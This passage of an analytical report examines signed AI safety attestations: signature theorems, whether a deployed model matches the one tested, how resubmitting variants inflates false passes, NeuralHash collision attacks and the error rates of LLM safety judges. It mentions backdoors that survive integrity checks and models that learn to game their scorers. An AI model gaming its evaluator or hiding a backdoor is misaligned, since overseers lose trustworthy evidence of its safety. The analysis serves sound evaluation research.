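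Other designers make similar disclaimers. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes receipts for models that run on secure hardware. It describes them as evidence, "not an appraisal verdict", because a separate verifier still has to assess the hardware's report. CoSAI notes that signing a model does not guarantee its performance, fairness or robustness.

In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a checkpoint that admits a model to an organisation's systems only after verifying signed claims about it, including a summary of test results. If the evidence is insufficient, the checkpoint quarantines the model. But they concede that integrity checks can't rule out a backdoor, harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a rare trigger. A model that already had a backdoor when the laboratory hashed it will still match its digest.

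### Theorems about signed evidence

Kao (2026) proves theorems about such records in *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows*. The intended uses include clinical trials and medical AI, where an auditor may need to check an event years later. The signer describes aspects of the event, such as its inputs, its outputs and the model version, in separate strings, then hashes each string to a fixed-length field and signs the list of fields. Kao finds that 8 to 12 fields are usually enough. The process takes little computation, since a prototype produced about 35,000 signed items per second on synthetic data without using multiple processor cores in parallel.

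The theorems assume that the hash function is collision-resistant and the signature scheme is existentially unforgeable. They rely on a random oracle only if the signature scheme's own proof does.

The first theorem is that an attacker can't find two different events that pass verification with the same fields and signature. If the events differ, at least one field is the hash of two different strings, which is a collision. Kao bounds the attacker's chance of success by the number of fields times the chance of finding a collision. The bound includes the number of fields because the collision finder guesses which field to examine, but this factor isn't needed, since the collision finder could examine them all.

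The second theorem covers an attacker who can get signed evidence for any events they like and tries to produce valid evidence for a new event. As in the composition theorem, a successful attacker must have found a collision or forged a signature.

The third theorem concerns a log of many items. The log keeper starts with a string of zeros and, for each item, replaces the current value with the hash of that value and the item together, so the final digest depends on the whole sequence. Kao argues that anyone who found two different logs with the same final digest would have found a collision. This is correct for logs of equal length, but the proof has a gap when the lengths differ. Suppose someone found an item that, hashed together with the initial zeros, gave zeros again. They could insert it at the start of any log without changing the final digest. Collision resistance alone doesn't exclude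 this, although nobody knows how to do it with SHA-256. Storing the number of items next to the final digest closes the gap.

None of the three theorems concerns whether a record is true. In the second theorem, the attacker makes up the events and the signer signs them all, as the notary does in the definition of existential unforgeability. Kao writes that valid evidence can come only from "honest executions", but the proof shows only that the evidence came from the holder of the key. If the laboratory signed a record that Heron-2 gave 4 harmful answers when it actually gave 400, all three theorems would still hold.

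The theorems also assume that different events always produce different strings, and Kao leaves it to the system's designer to ensure this. If the laboratory's record omits the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives a model), a test with strict safety instructions and a test with none could produce the same record.

### Which system did the evaluator test?

The digest of Heron-2 identifies its weights exactly, but a user of a hosted model has no files to hash, because the model runs on the provider's computers. The user interacts with a combination of weights, system prompts, search tools, misuse filters and server software. The provider can change any of these without changing the model's public name.

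Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that a safety claim about such a service needs a property they call referential stability. They use "resolution" for the mechanism that leads from an identifier, such as a model name, to an actual configuration of the system. The resolution is stable for an identifier in a given context, such as a period of time, a country or a group of users, if it leads to the same configuration every time.

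A safety claim is "bound" if this holds throughout the context where people will use it. Otherwise it is "unbound". An unbound claim may be true of the configuration the evaluator tested, but nobody can use the identifier to find that configuration again. The version-control system Git has both kinds of identifier. The hash of a saved version always leads to that version, while a branch name leads to whichever version on the branch is newest.

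Ristea and Mavroudis give two examples of what can go wrong. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and the company withdrew it within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout, so researchers who had tested it a few days earlier couldn't tell whether their results still applied. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in Europe and the United States intervened, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

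A laboratory that tests a model before release faces the same difficulty when it wants to know whether the public later gets the same model. The difficulty also arises when another company hosts a model, since that company may run a compressed or altered copy under the original name.

Some of OpenAI's services return a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which the company has described as identifying the configuration that produced the answer. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the fingerprint could serve as a stable identifier. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026 they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. They sent the same prompt in batches of 100 from one account with the same settings, so only the time varied on their side.

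| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The dated names are meant to refer to fixed versions, but none had a stable fingerprint. Even for the most stable one, two answers picked at random from the two months would share a fingerprint less than a fifth of the time.

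This is good evidence that the fingerprint can't identify a system for a safety claim, but much weaker evidence that the models' behaviour kept changing, because Ristea and Mavroudis compared fingerprints and not answers. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint covers, and some of the variation may come from hardware or server software that has little effect on the answers. But a relying party can't distinguish a change in hardware or server software from the removal of a safety filter, so it can't tell whether an attestation applies. OpenAI now describes the fingerprint field as deprecated, and its newer interface doesn't return it.

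A provider could instead use secure hardware to hash the weights and software during the evaluation and during public use, and show that the digests match. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this was one to four years away. Without the provider's help, outsiders can send test prompts at intervals and look for changes in the answers. This can reveal an accidental change, but a provider who knows the prompts can tune a new configuration to answer them as the old one did. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore suggest keeping some prompts secret and replacing them regularly.

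*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, proposes that providers sign every answer. The signed data would include a digest of the deployed weights, which a user could compare with the digest in a safety attestation. The threats it lists include the silent substitution of a cheaper model. But the provider's software fills in the digest, so a dishonest provider could run the cheaper model and sign the digest of the better one. The format has a field for evidence from secure hardware, and without that evidence the user has to trust the provider about which model ran.

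### How likely is a valid pass for an unsafe system?

These problems can be combined in one estimate. Suppose a developer submits a single unsafe system x to the laboratory, once. "Unsafe" means unsafe by the evaluator's own standard, for example because x would give harmful answers to more than 0.5% of dangerous requests. A relying party that uses x nevertheless holds a "pass" with a valid signature. There are five ways this could have happened:

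1. Nobody used the laboratory's key to sign that digest, so someone has forged the signature.
2. Someone used the key to sign the same digest for a different record, or the model files have the same digest as different files. Either way, there is a collision.
3. The record is genuine but describes another system.
4. The record describes x, and the laboratory honestly reported the evaluator's verdict, which was a false pass.
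5. The record describes x, but the evaluator never passed it. The laboratory was dishonest, or someone else had control of its key or its records.

At least one of these must be true, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

P(valid "pass" for x) ≤ P(forgery) + P(collision) + P(wrong system) + β + P(dishonest or compromised signer).

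Here β is the false-pass rate, the share of unsafe systems like x that the evaluator passes. The inequality holds even if the five events are related, as when a dishonest developer is more likely both to deploy the wrong system and to bribe the laboratory.

For illustration, assume 2^-100 for forgery, 2^-100 for a collision, 1% for the wrong system, 5% for β and 0 for the signer. The total is 0.06 + 2^-99, or about 6%. The two cryptographic terms contribute only about 1.6 × 10^-30 of that. The following table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

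| Change | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| Forgery and collision fall to 2^-200 each | 6% |
| Forgery and collision rise to 2^-20 each | 6.0002% |
| Wrong system falls to 0 | 5% |
| False-pass rate falls to 1% | 2% |
| Dishonest or compromised signer rises to 5% | 11% |

Even perfect cryptography would leave the limit at 6%. The laboratory still needs a signature, because without one anybody could write "PASSED" in a record and the first term could be close to 1. But once forgery is much less likely than a false pass, reducing the chance of forgery further has no visible effect on the limit.

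The figure of 2^-100 assumes that nobody has a better attack than the known ones. Chueayen's format uses Ed25519 and Sharif's uses ECDSA with a 256-bit curve, and the NSA's recent advisory lists both. A relying party that thinks there is a 1% chance that an attacker can already forge such signatures should use 1% for the first term, which raises the total to 7%. Moving to a signature scheme that depends on a different hard problem would then be worthwhile, but would only bring the total back to about 6%.

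The assumption of 0 for the signer is generous, especially if the developer issues its own attestations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates self-reported evaluations as giving very little confidence on their own. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an IETF standard, aims to discourage dishonesty by having the issuer register each signed statement with a service that keeps a permanent log and returns a receipt. If the laboratory registered both a "fail" and a "pass" for the same system, an auditor could find the contradiction. But the service doesn't check whether a statement is true, and the issuer may encrypt it. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers" but say that it holds them accountable.

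The 6% limits how often an unsafe system gets a valid pass. The share of valid passes that go to unsafe systems also depends on what fraction of the submitted systems are unsafe. If one in ten is unsafe and every safe system passes, unsafe systems receive at most 0.1 × 0.06 / (0.1 × 0.06 + 0.9), or about 0.7%, of the passes. If nine in ten are unsafe, the limit is about 35%.

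## Can an automated evaluator be idealised as a hash function is?

Treating an automated evaluator as a random oracle would be useless, because a random answer carries no information about safety. A signed "pass" would be trustworthy if the evaluator were always right, but that is a much stronger assumption. The weaker assumption that its errors are rare and independent gives little protection if a developer can submit many versions of a system.

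### Comparing a hash function with an evaluator

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a good example of an automated evaluator. It sends a chat model prompts that cover 12 categories of hazard. *AILuminate* (2025) explains that a group of language models fine-tuned for the purpose then decides which responses violate a written standard, and people rate a small percentage of the responses to check the group's accuracy. People wrote all 24,000 prompts in version 1.0, according to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026). MLCommons publishes some as a practice test and hides the rest for the official one. Its *Robust Assessment Standard* says this is to stop developers from fitting their systems to the test.

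The table compares an evaluator E of this kind with a hash function H such as SHA-256.

| | Hash function H | Automated evaluator E |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change? | No, a standard fixes it | Yes, its maintainers replace prompts and judging models |
| Is it public? | Yes | Often only in part |
| Does it repeat its answer? | Always | Not always |
| Who can recompute the answer? | Anyone who has the message | Only someone who has the system, the prompts and the judging models |
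| How long is the answer? | 256 bits | As little as one bit, "pass" or "fail" |
| Can two inputs share an answer? | Yes, but nobody can find such a pair | Yes, by design |

Repeatability is a problem because language models usually choose their words partly at random. *PotARCin* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 185 of 400 visual puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both, so the result changed on 81 puzzles. With a pass mark of 187, the same model would have failed once and passed once. This variation came from the model taking the test, but a language model that judges the answers can vary in the same way.

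The last row of the table shows why collision resistance has no counterpart for verdicts. Every safe system should get the same verdict, and with only two possible verdicts, any three systems include two that share one. The harmful event is more specific than a collision, because it requires an unsafe system to get the verdict meant for safe ones. Comparing verdicts can't reveal this, because it depends on how the system behaves.

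### Who can check the answer?

A relying party that verifies a signature computes H(m) from its own copy of the message, so it doesn't have to trust the signer to hash correctly. But the verdict v in a safety attestation is only a field in the signed record, so a relying party that can't run the evaluation itself has to trust the signer that v = E(x).

An outsider usually cannot run the automated evaluator, because both sides have something to hide, as Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) describe in *Double Blind Evals*. An outside evaluator that sends its prompts through a developer's ordinary interface reveals them in plain text, and they may end up in the training data of later models. The developer guards the model's weights because they are valuable and others could misuse them. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's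 weights to keep a benchmark secret. They also point out that whoever runs the computation could run a different program and return false results.

They tested a way round the problem by running Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private AILuminate prompts inside secure hardware, which kept each side's secrets from the other. This gives the two parties evidence about which program ran, but a third party who reads the attestation later still can't repeat the test.

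Even a relying party with full access would face results that vary between runs. A recomputed digest that differs by a single bit shows that something is certainly wrong, but if a repeated evaluation gives "fail" instead of "pass", the signer may have lied or the system may be near the pass mark.

### What would a random oracle say about safety?

Suppose E were a random oracle that answered "pass" or "fail" with equal probability for each new system. Its answer would not depend on what the system does, so it would pass half of the safe systems and half of the unsafe ones. If 10% of all systems were unsafe, 10% of those that passed would be unsafe too. That share would still be 10% if the oracle passed only 1% of systems, because it would pass 1% of each group.

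A developer whose system failed could also change one unimportant byte in its files, which would make it a new input with a new random answer. If passing and failing were equally likely, getting a pass this way would take two attempts on average.

The proof for the full-domain hash depends on this indifference to meaning. Its reduction can choose the oracle's answers because no digest is more correct than any other. A safety verdict has a correct value before anyone asks for it, so a proof can't assign it freely. Correlation intractability, the stronger property that no family of hash functions fully achieves, wouldn't help either. It covers only relations that a random oracle almost never satisfies, and a random oracle with one-bit answers passes unsafe systems half the time.

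People who rely on a signed "pass" tacitly assume a different ideal, which we can call a truth oracle. This imaginary function returns "pass" if a system is safe and "fail" if it isn't. A short program can imitate a random oracle perfectly, as the challenger does in the forgery game, so access to one doesn't let anybody solve a hard problem. To imitate a truth oracle, a program would have to judge correctly whether any given system is safe. The evaluator was built to solve that problem, so assuming a truth oracle means assuming the problem has already been solved.

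The two idealisations also fail in different ways. The known signature schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function are artificial. The truth-oracle assumption, by contrast, fails whenever an evaluator passes even one unsafe system, and no real evaluator has a measured error rate of zero on every kind of input.

### Errors as independent coin flips

A more generous test of the analogy allows the evaluator some errors but assumes that they are as convenient as a random oracle's answers. Each time someone submits an unsafe system, the evaluator passes it with probability β = 5%, independently of all earlier results.

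Chance alone could produce errors like this. The laboratory that tested Heron-2 passes any model that gives at most 10 harmful answers to 2,000 dangerous requests. A model that would give harmful answers to 0.85% of all such requests is unsafe by the laboratory's 0.5% standard and would average 17 harmful answers per test. If the laboratory draws new requests at random for every test and the judging model makes no mistakes, the unsafe model will still pass about 5% of the time.

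Now suppose the developer submits k versions of an unsafe system, none safer than the first, and stops when one passes. All k fail with probability 0.95^k, so at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.95^k. For k = 50 this is about 92%.

The effect on a relying party depends on how many systems are unsafe to begin with. Suppose that 10% are, and that a safe system passes each test with probability 95%. After a single submission, the share of passing systems that are unsafe is

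0.1 × 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%.

If every developer may try up to 50 times, nearly all safe systems and 92% of unsafe ones eventually pass. The unsafe share of the systems that pass is then 0.1 × 0.92 / (0.1 × 0.92 + 0.9), or about 9%.

| Submissions allowed (k) | Chance that an unsafe system gets a pass | Unsafe share of systems with a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 23% | 2.5% |
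| 10 | 40% | 4.3% |
| 20 | 64% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 92% | 9.3% |

Without any evaluation the share would be 10%, so a pass after up to 50 attempts gives the relying party almost no information. The attestation looks the same in every row because it describes only the successful attempt. The earlier 6% limit on the probability that an unsafe system gets a valid pass assumed a single submission, and it rises to about 93% with 50 submissions.

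For a hash function, the equivalent of a false pass is a new file that happens to have the digest already in the record. With an ideal 256-bit hash, the chance of this is 2^-256 per attempt, or about 2^-250 after 50 attempts. This is so small that even an attacker who tried 2^60 files would have a chance of only 2^-196. To keep the chance of a false pass below 5% over 50 submissions, the evaluator would need a β of about 0.1%.

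Developers submit many versions when the rules allow it. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few favoured companies could test many variants privately and publish only the best result. Its simulations show how a family of weaker models can overtake a stronger rival this way. According to Trask and colleagues, one leading developer tested 27 variants. If these had been unsafe systems facing an evaluator with a β of 5%, there would have been a 75% chance that at least one would have passed. Chatbot Arena doesn't measure safety, and some of the chosen variants may really have been better, so the case shows only that the practice exists.

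Real errors are unlikely to be independent, which can help or hurt the relying party. If an evaluator reliably detects a particular fault, 50 versions with that fault will all fail. But if it reliably misses some fault, a developer who discovers this can pass every time. The coin-flip model also leaves out what a developer learns from failed attempts. Unlike a message being hashed, the system under test may also contribute to the errors. NIST warns that scoring functions must resist gaming by the models they assess, some of which may have learned this behaviour during training.

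### A hash function that was learned

Apple's NeuralHash lies somewhere between a hash function and an evaluator. Its output has a fixed length, like a hash function's, but a neural network computes it from the content of a picture. Apple presented it in 2021 as part of a plan to find known images of child sexual abuse among photos users were uploading to iCloud. Pictures that look the same should get the same 96-bit hash, even if one has been resized or compressed, and pictures that look different should get different hashes. Some collisions are therefore intended, as with an evaluator, and the function has to produce these while avoiding harmful ones.

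It did this badly when attackers chose the inputs. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) altered 10,000 ordinary pictures and made about 90% of them produce the same hash as an unrelated picture. The changes were often hard to see. In separate tests, they changed a picture's hash, which would let it escape detection, in 98% to 100% of cases. The hashes also revealed something about the pictures. Given only the hash, a simple classifier picked the right one of 1,000 categories 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

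Apple withdrew the plan after strong criticism over privacy and security, but left NeuralHash on its devices. Five years later Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, showed that it also fails on unaltered photos. They hashed 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and found 12 collisions between pictures that looked different. The first came after about 2^16 photos, or roughly 70,000. An ideal 96-bit hash would need about 2^48, or 280 trillion.

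The function falls so far short because its output bits are neither balanced nor independent when the input is a face. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel calculate that, for such pictures, NeuralHash has about as many accidental collisions as an ideal hash of only 31 bits. Among 100 million face photos, about 5% would share a hash with a different-looking picture. NeuralHash also missed about two-thirds of the pairs that should have matched exactly. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, an older and widely used function, has 1,152-bit outputs but behaved like an ideal hash of 29 to 34 bits, depending on how close two outputs had to be to count as a match.

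The same test on pictures without people produced no false collisions, so testing NeuralHash only on those pictures would not have revealed its weakness on faces. Likewise, an evaluator's good results on one kind of system don't establish how it will perform on another.

These figures don't refute Apple's claim that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. That claim was about the whole system, which required around 30 matches before anyone looked at an account. The blog Educated Guesswork quotes Apple's description of a second, independent hash meant to reject pictures altered to fool the first. People would then have reviewed whatever remained. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also had no access to real abuse images, and their celebrity photos were mostly frontal portraits.

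Apple reproduced all of their results and told them it was investigating solutions. NeuralHash remains on Apple's devices for a purpose the company hasn't disclosed. A new version with very similar false-positive rates appeared on Macs in early 2024 without explanation.

NeuralHash is a small network with 1.8 million parameters, so its error rates are weak evidence of a modern evaluator's. But it shows that the length of a learned function's output is a poor indicator of how well the function resists mistakes or attacks.

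### Short summaries that stay correct

Cryptographers have studied whether a short summary of data can preserve a meaningful property even when an attacker chooses the data. *Adversarially Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions* (Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) calls a function h property-preserving if anyone can tell from h(x) and h(y) whether x and y have some relation P, such as being nearly identical.

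Older definitions required only that, for any two inputs fixed in advance, a randomly drawn h would almost certainly give the right answer. This says nothing about an attacker who first studies h and then looks for inputs on which it fails. Boyle and colleagues therefore define four levels of security by what the attacker can see:

1. nothing about h;
2. only the final yes-or-no answers for inputs of the attacker's choice;
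3. those answers and the hashes themselves;
4. the complete description of h.

If P is "x and y are equal", the fourth level is ordinary collision resistance, so the definition extends collision resistance to other properties.

Boyle and colleagues achieved the fourth level for deciding whether two strings of bits differ in few positions or many. Their function selects many overlapping groups of positions and applies an ordinary collision-resistant hash to the bits in each group. Most digests match if the strings differ in only a few positions, because most groups are unaffected, and most digests differ if the strings differ in many. The groups are arranged so that an attacker can't confine many differences to a few groups. The attacker would have to find a collision in the ordinary hash to make the function give a wrong answer.

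Fleischhacker and Simkin write in *Robust Property-Preserving Hash Functions for Hamming Distance and More* that locality-sensitive hashing lacks this kind of guarantee. NeuralHash uses locality-sensitive hashing as its last step.

The guarantee doesn't cover pairs of strings whose distance falls between "few" and "many", for which the function may give any answer. For some properties, no such function can exist. Suppose h(x) were shorter than x but still allowed anyone to check whether the number x is greater than any chosen y. By repeatedly halving the range of possible values, they could recover a 1,000-bit x with 1,000 comparisons. The hash would then contain all the information in x, which is impossible because it is shorter than x. Boyle and colleagues use a similar argument to rule out an exact test of whether two strings differ in more than half their positions.

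A safety verdict concerns one fixed property of a single input, a case that Boyle and colleagues mention in a footnote and leave aside. A more basic obstacle to applying their theory is that it starts from an exact definition of P. The theory can show that a summary preserves a property, but it can't define "safe" or provide a way to tell whether a system is safe.

Their second level of security does help explain when a secret evaluator leaks. If P has a definite answer for every input and h almost never errs, the attacker could have worked out each answer without asking, so the answers reveal nothing about h. If P has no definite answer for some inputs, h's answers on those inputs can reveal information about h, sometimes enough to reconstruct it. Similarly, a developer learns little about a hidden test from verdicts that the developer's own tests had predicted, and more from borderline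 cases and the hidden test's mistakes.

### Can secrecy protect an evaluator?

Cryptography has an old rule that a system should not depend on secrecy about how it works. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it, and Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the rule to AI in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*. They grant that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but warn that relying on secrecy creates a false sense of security.

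The rule still allows a secret key, and a hidden test set works somewhat like one. Designers can publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so, while hiding the prompts, answer keys and scoring thresholds. Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend this division in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* and cite the SAT, the American university entrance test, as a precedent. The College Board keeps the current questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well it predicts university grades.

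A theoretical argument also supports hiding the prompts. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, considers a developer that trains a model to score as well as possible. If the developer knows which tasks the test contains, it gains nothing from improving on any others. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random and keeps the choice secret, the developer does best by improving on every task it thinks might come up, which can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of.

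The benefit declines as the developer sees which tasks come up. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 4B × t/(t + F), where t is the number of tasks revealed so far, F is the number of possible tasks and B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any one task. The loss can never exceed B anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing once t reaches a third of F. With 1,000 possible tasks and 10 revealed per round, that takes 34 rounds. The evaluator can restore the incentive only by continually adding tasks it had missed.

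A secure signature scheme withstands an attacker who collects as many signatures as time allows, but each verdict from a hidden test can reveal a little about the prompts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to bound the effect. Suppose that any unsafe system chosen without knowledge of the prompts passes with probability at most β. A developer who has received b bits of feedback could have been told at most 2^b different things, and may choose a different system in response to each. The probability that it next chooses an unsafe system that passes is therefore at most 2^b × β.

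This limit depends heavily on what the laboratory reports. If it reports only "pass" or "fail" and the developer stops at the first pass, the only possible history before each new submission is a series of fails. The developer could therefore have planned the whole sequence in advance, and the chance of a false pass in k submissions is at most k × β. If the laboratory instead reports the exact number of harmful answers out of 2,000, each report can carry almost 11 bits, and after five reports the limit is about 2^55 × β. This is a worst case, and a real developer would extract far less information, but it is a good reason to publish as little as possible about each result and to have rules that limit repeated testing.

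Hidden tests have also worn out in practice, or at least raised concern that they might. Four successive competitions based on the ARC visual puzzles, including the 2024 ARC Prize, used the same 100 hidden tasks from 2019. By the end of 2024 contestants had received about 10,000 scores on them, and *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) acknowledged that each score could reveal a "tiny but non-zero amount of information". The organisers created two new sets of 120 tasks, one for scores during the competition and one for the final result. They consider the second set free from leaks in theory, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concedes that the first carries some risk because companies' models have received its tasks through their ordinary interfaces. This exposes the questions themselves, which is far worse than leaking a few bits of information through scores.

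*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* is more reassuring. It examined over a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where contestants could repeatedly check their progress against a hidden test set, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. But a separate test set, used only once, decided the final ranking, so contestants had nothing to gain from exploiting the first one. A developer that only needs to pass an evaluation has a stronger motive to exploit it.

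Secrecy also affects who finds an evaluator's flaws. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose between examining open systems and closed ones, which take more effort to examine. Malicious hackers usually gain more from a flaw than well-meaning ones do, so they are more willing to make that effort. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, the first person to find a flaw is more likely to exploit it if the system is closed than if it is open. The proof assumes that at least some well-meaning hackers can examine an open system with no effort.

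Their model covers software, not test sets, but the incentives are similar. A developer that finds a way to get a false pass can profit from it, while an outside researcher who finds the same fault gains little more than credit. The developer also sees the evaluator's verdict on every version it submits, and sees the prompts too if the test runs through its own interface. Keeping the whole evaluator secret may therefore hinder the researchers who would report a fault more than the developer who would exploit it.

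## How often, and in what ways, do automated evaluators err?

In studies from late 2025 and 2026, language models judged the safety of individual answers, and their rate of agreement with people was mostly between 87% and 95%. In the two studies that give enough detail, they missed between 1% and 13% of the unsafe answers. Some of this error is random and changes when the judge runs again. Researchers measure the random error fairly well, but they know less about mistakes that recur every time and that different models share. They have hardly measured how much the error grows when developers optimise their systems against an evaluator's score.

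### Agreement with people

Researchers usually check a language-model judge by having people label some of the same answers. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations that mix text and pictures, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as its judge. In a manual audit of 300 conversations, the judge's safety label matched the human one on 269, or 89.7%. This agreement rate does not distinguish between missing an unsafe answer, which helps an unsafe system pass, and wrongly flagging a safe one.

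*Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) examined assistants that store memories of earlier sessions, using an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, as the judge. A human annotator checked the judge's labels on 855 pairs of answers, each with one answer given with the stored memories and one without.

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) studied how language and tense affect the way models handle harmful requests. Two safety experts labelled 270 responses, and by their labels the automated judge missed 26 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The study's other figures imply that about 195 responses were unsafe, so the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. The study reports lower rates, 9.6% and 3.7%, because it divides both counts by all 270 responses.

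| Answers judged | Agreement | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants without memories | 95% | 4 of 83 (5%) | 35 of 772 (5%) |
| Assistants with memories | 87% | 2 of 177 (1%) | 112 of 678 (17%) |
| Responses to harmful requests | 87% | 26 of about 195 (13%) | 10 of about 75 (13%) |

The last two rows have the same overall agreement, but one judge missed hardly any unsafe answers and the other missed more than one in eight. The samples are also small. With only 177 unsafe answers, a true miss rate of 4% would be consistent with the 1% in the table.

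Raw agreement depends heavily on how many responses are unsafe. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small open model as a judge on 54 responses, seven of which broke the rules. A judge that called every response compliant would have been right on 47 of the 54, or 87%. On most kinds of label, the model did about as well as a judge that always gave the same answer, even though the model's instructions described the expected behaviour for each item.

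Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for chance. It equals (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a kappa of 0.69 with each other. The kappa between the automated judge and the human labels, calculated from the published figures, is almost the same, (0.867 − 0.572)/(1 − 0.572) ≈ 0.69. Some of the judge's errors are therefore probably cases on which careful people also disagree. When experts disagree this much, the miss rate depends partly on whose labels are treated as correct.

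### Where automated judges do well

In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two language models scored answers from 1 to 5 against twenty written safety principles. On a balanced sample of 80 examples, the kappa between the model judges and human annotators was 0.74 for whether a final answer was unsafe. On every measure in the study, the judges agreed with the annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

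Results for *MUSE* (2026), which used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a judge, were more mixed. The judge sorted responses into five levels, which the researchers then split into two groups. With one cutoff, the judge's kappa with people was 0.61, compared with 0.56 between people. With another, it was 0.57, compared with 0.69. The comparison between people used only 50 items, so neither difference is very reliable. Another 30 items had no valid verdict because a content policy had blocked them. An evaluation needs a rule for such cases, since leaving them out could remove some of the most dangerous answers.

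A judge's task is much easier if it has a correct answer to compare with. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of elementary questions from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked responses against reference answers or rubrics. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the responses marked wrong and considered only about 3% of them possibly correct. The review didn't cover the responses marked right, so it doesn't show how often the grader accepts a wrong answer.

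An evaluator's error rate also depends on its criteria. *RASET* (2026) compared several automated evaluators with the majority label from three people who judged whether each of 150 responses was harmful. Some standard evaluators raised many false alarms, largely because they counted garbled or useless text as a successful attack. The closest match to the human labels came from requiring a response to violate the rules, read as valid prose and score at least 4 for quality. Requiring a score of 5 eliminated the false alarms but made the evaluator miss more harmful responses that were not as detailed as possible. Because the sample stayed the same throughout, this is fairly direct evidence that the criteria affect the results. Whoever sets the threshold therefore partly decides which kind of error the evaluator makes.

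### From single answers to a verdict on a system

These studies measure evaluators' mistakes about single answers, whereas an attestation's false-pass rate β concerns whole systems, and the two can differ a great deal.

Heron-2's laboratory allows at most 10 harmful answers out of 2,000. If its judge wrongly labeled 5% of safe answers as harmful, a model that never gave a harmful answer would get about 100 harmful labels and fail. The laboratory would need people to check the flagged answers. Checking that many is manageable and would remove the false alarms, but it wouldn't find the harmful answers that the judge missed.

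The unsafe model that averaged 17 harmful answers per test had about a 5% chance of passing with a perfect judge. If the judge misses 13% of harmful answers at random, it finds slightly fewer than 15 on average, and the model's chance of passing rises to about 13%.

The misses make an unsafe model much more likely to pass if they all concern the same subject. Suppose half of the model's harmful answers are on a subject where the judge never detects harm. The judge will then find 8.5 harmful answers on average, and the model will pass about 76% of the time. The judge's average miss rate across many models could still be 13%, so a small average error on single answers doesn't guarantee a small β for every unsafe system.

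### Running or rewording the same question

Kelly and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on whether a model's answer stays the same. Their 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that require the same skill but change details such as names, word order or the layout of a picture. Each of 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic answered every question six times.

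The five best models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it were asked each of the four questions in a family four times. By this measure, the five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The top five models had an average single-try accuracy of 96.9%. If their errors were independent, they would get all 16 answers right only about 60% of the time. They do much better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the rest came from questions it got right only sometimes.

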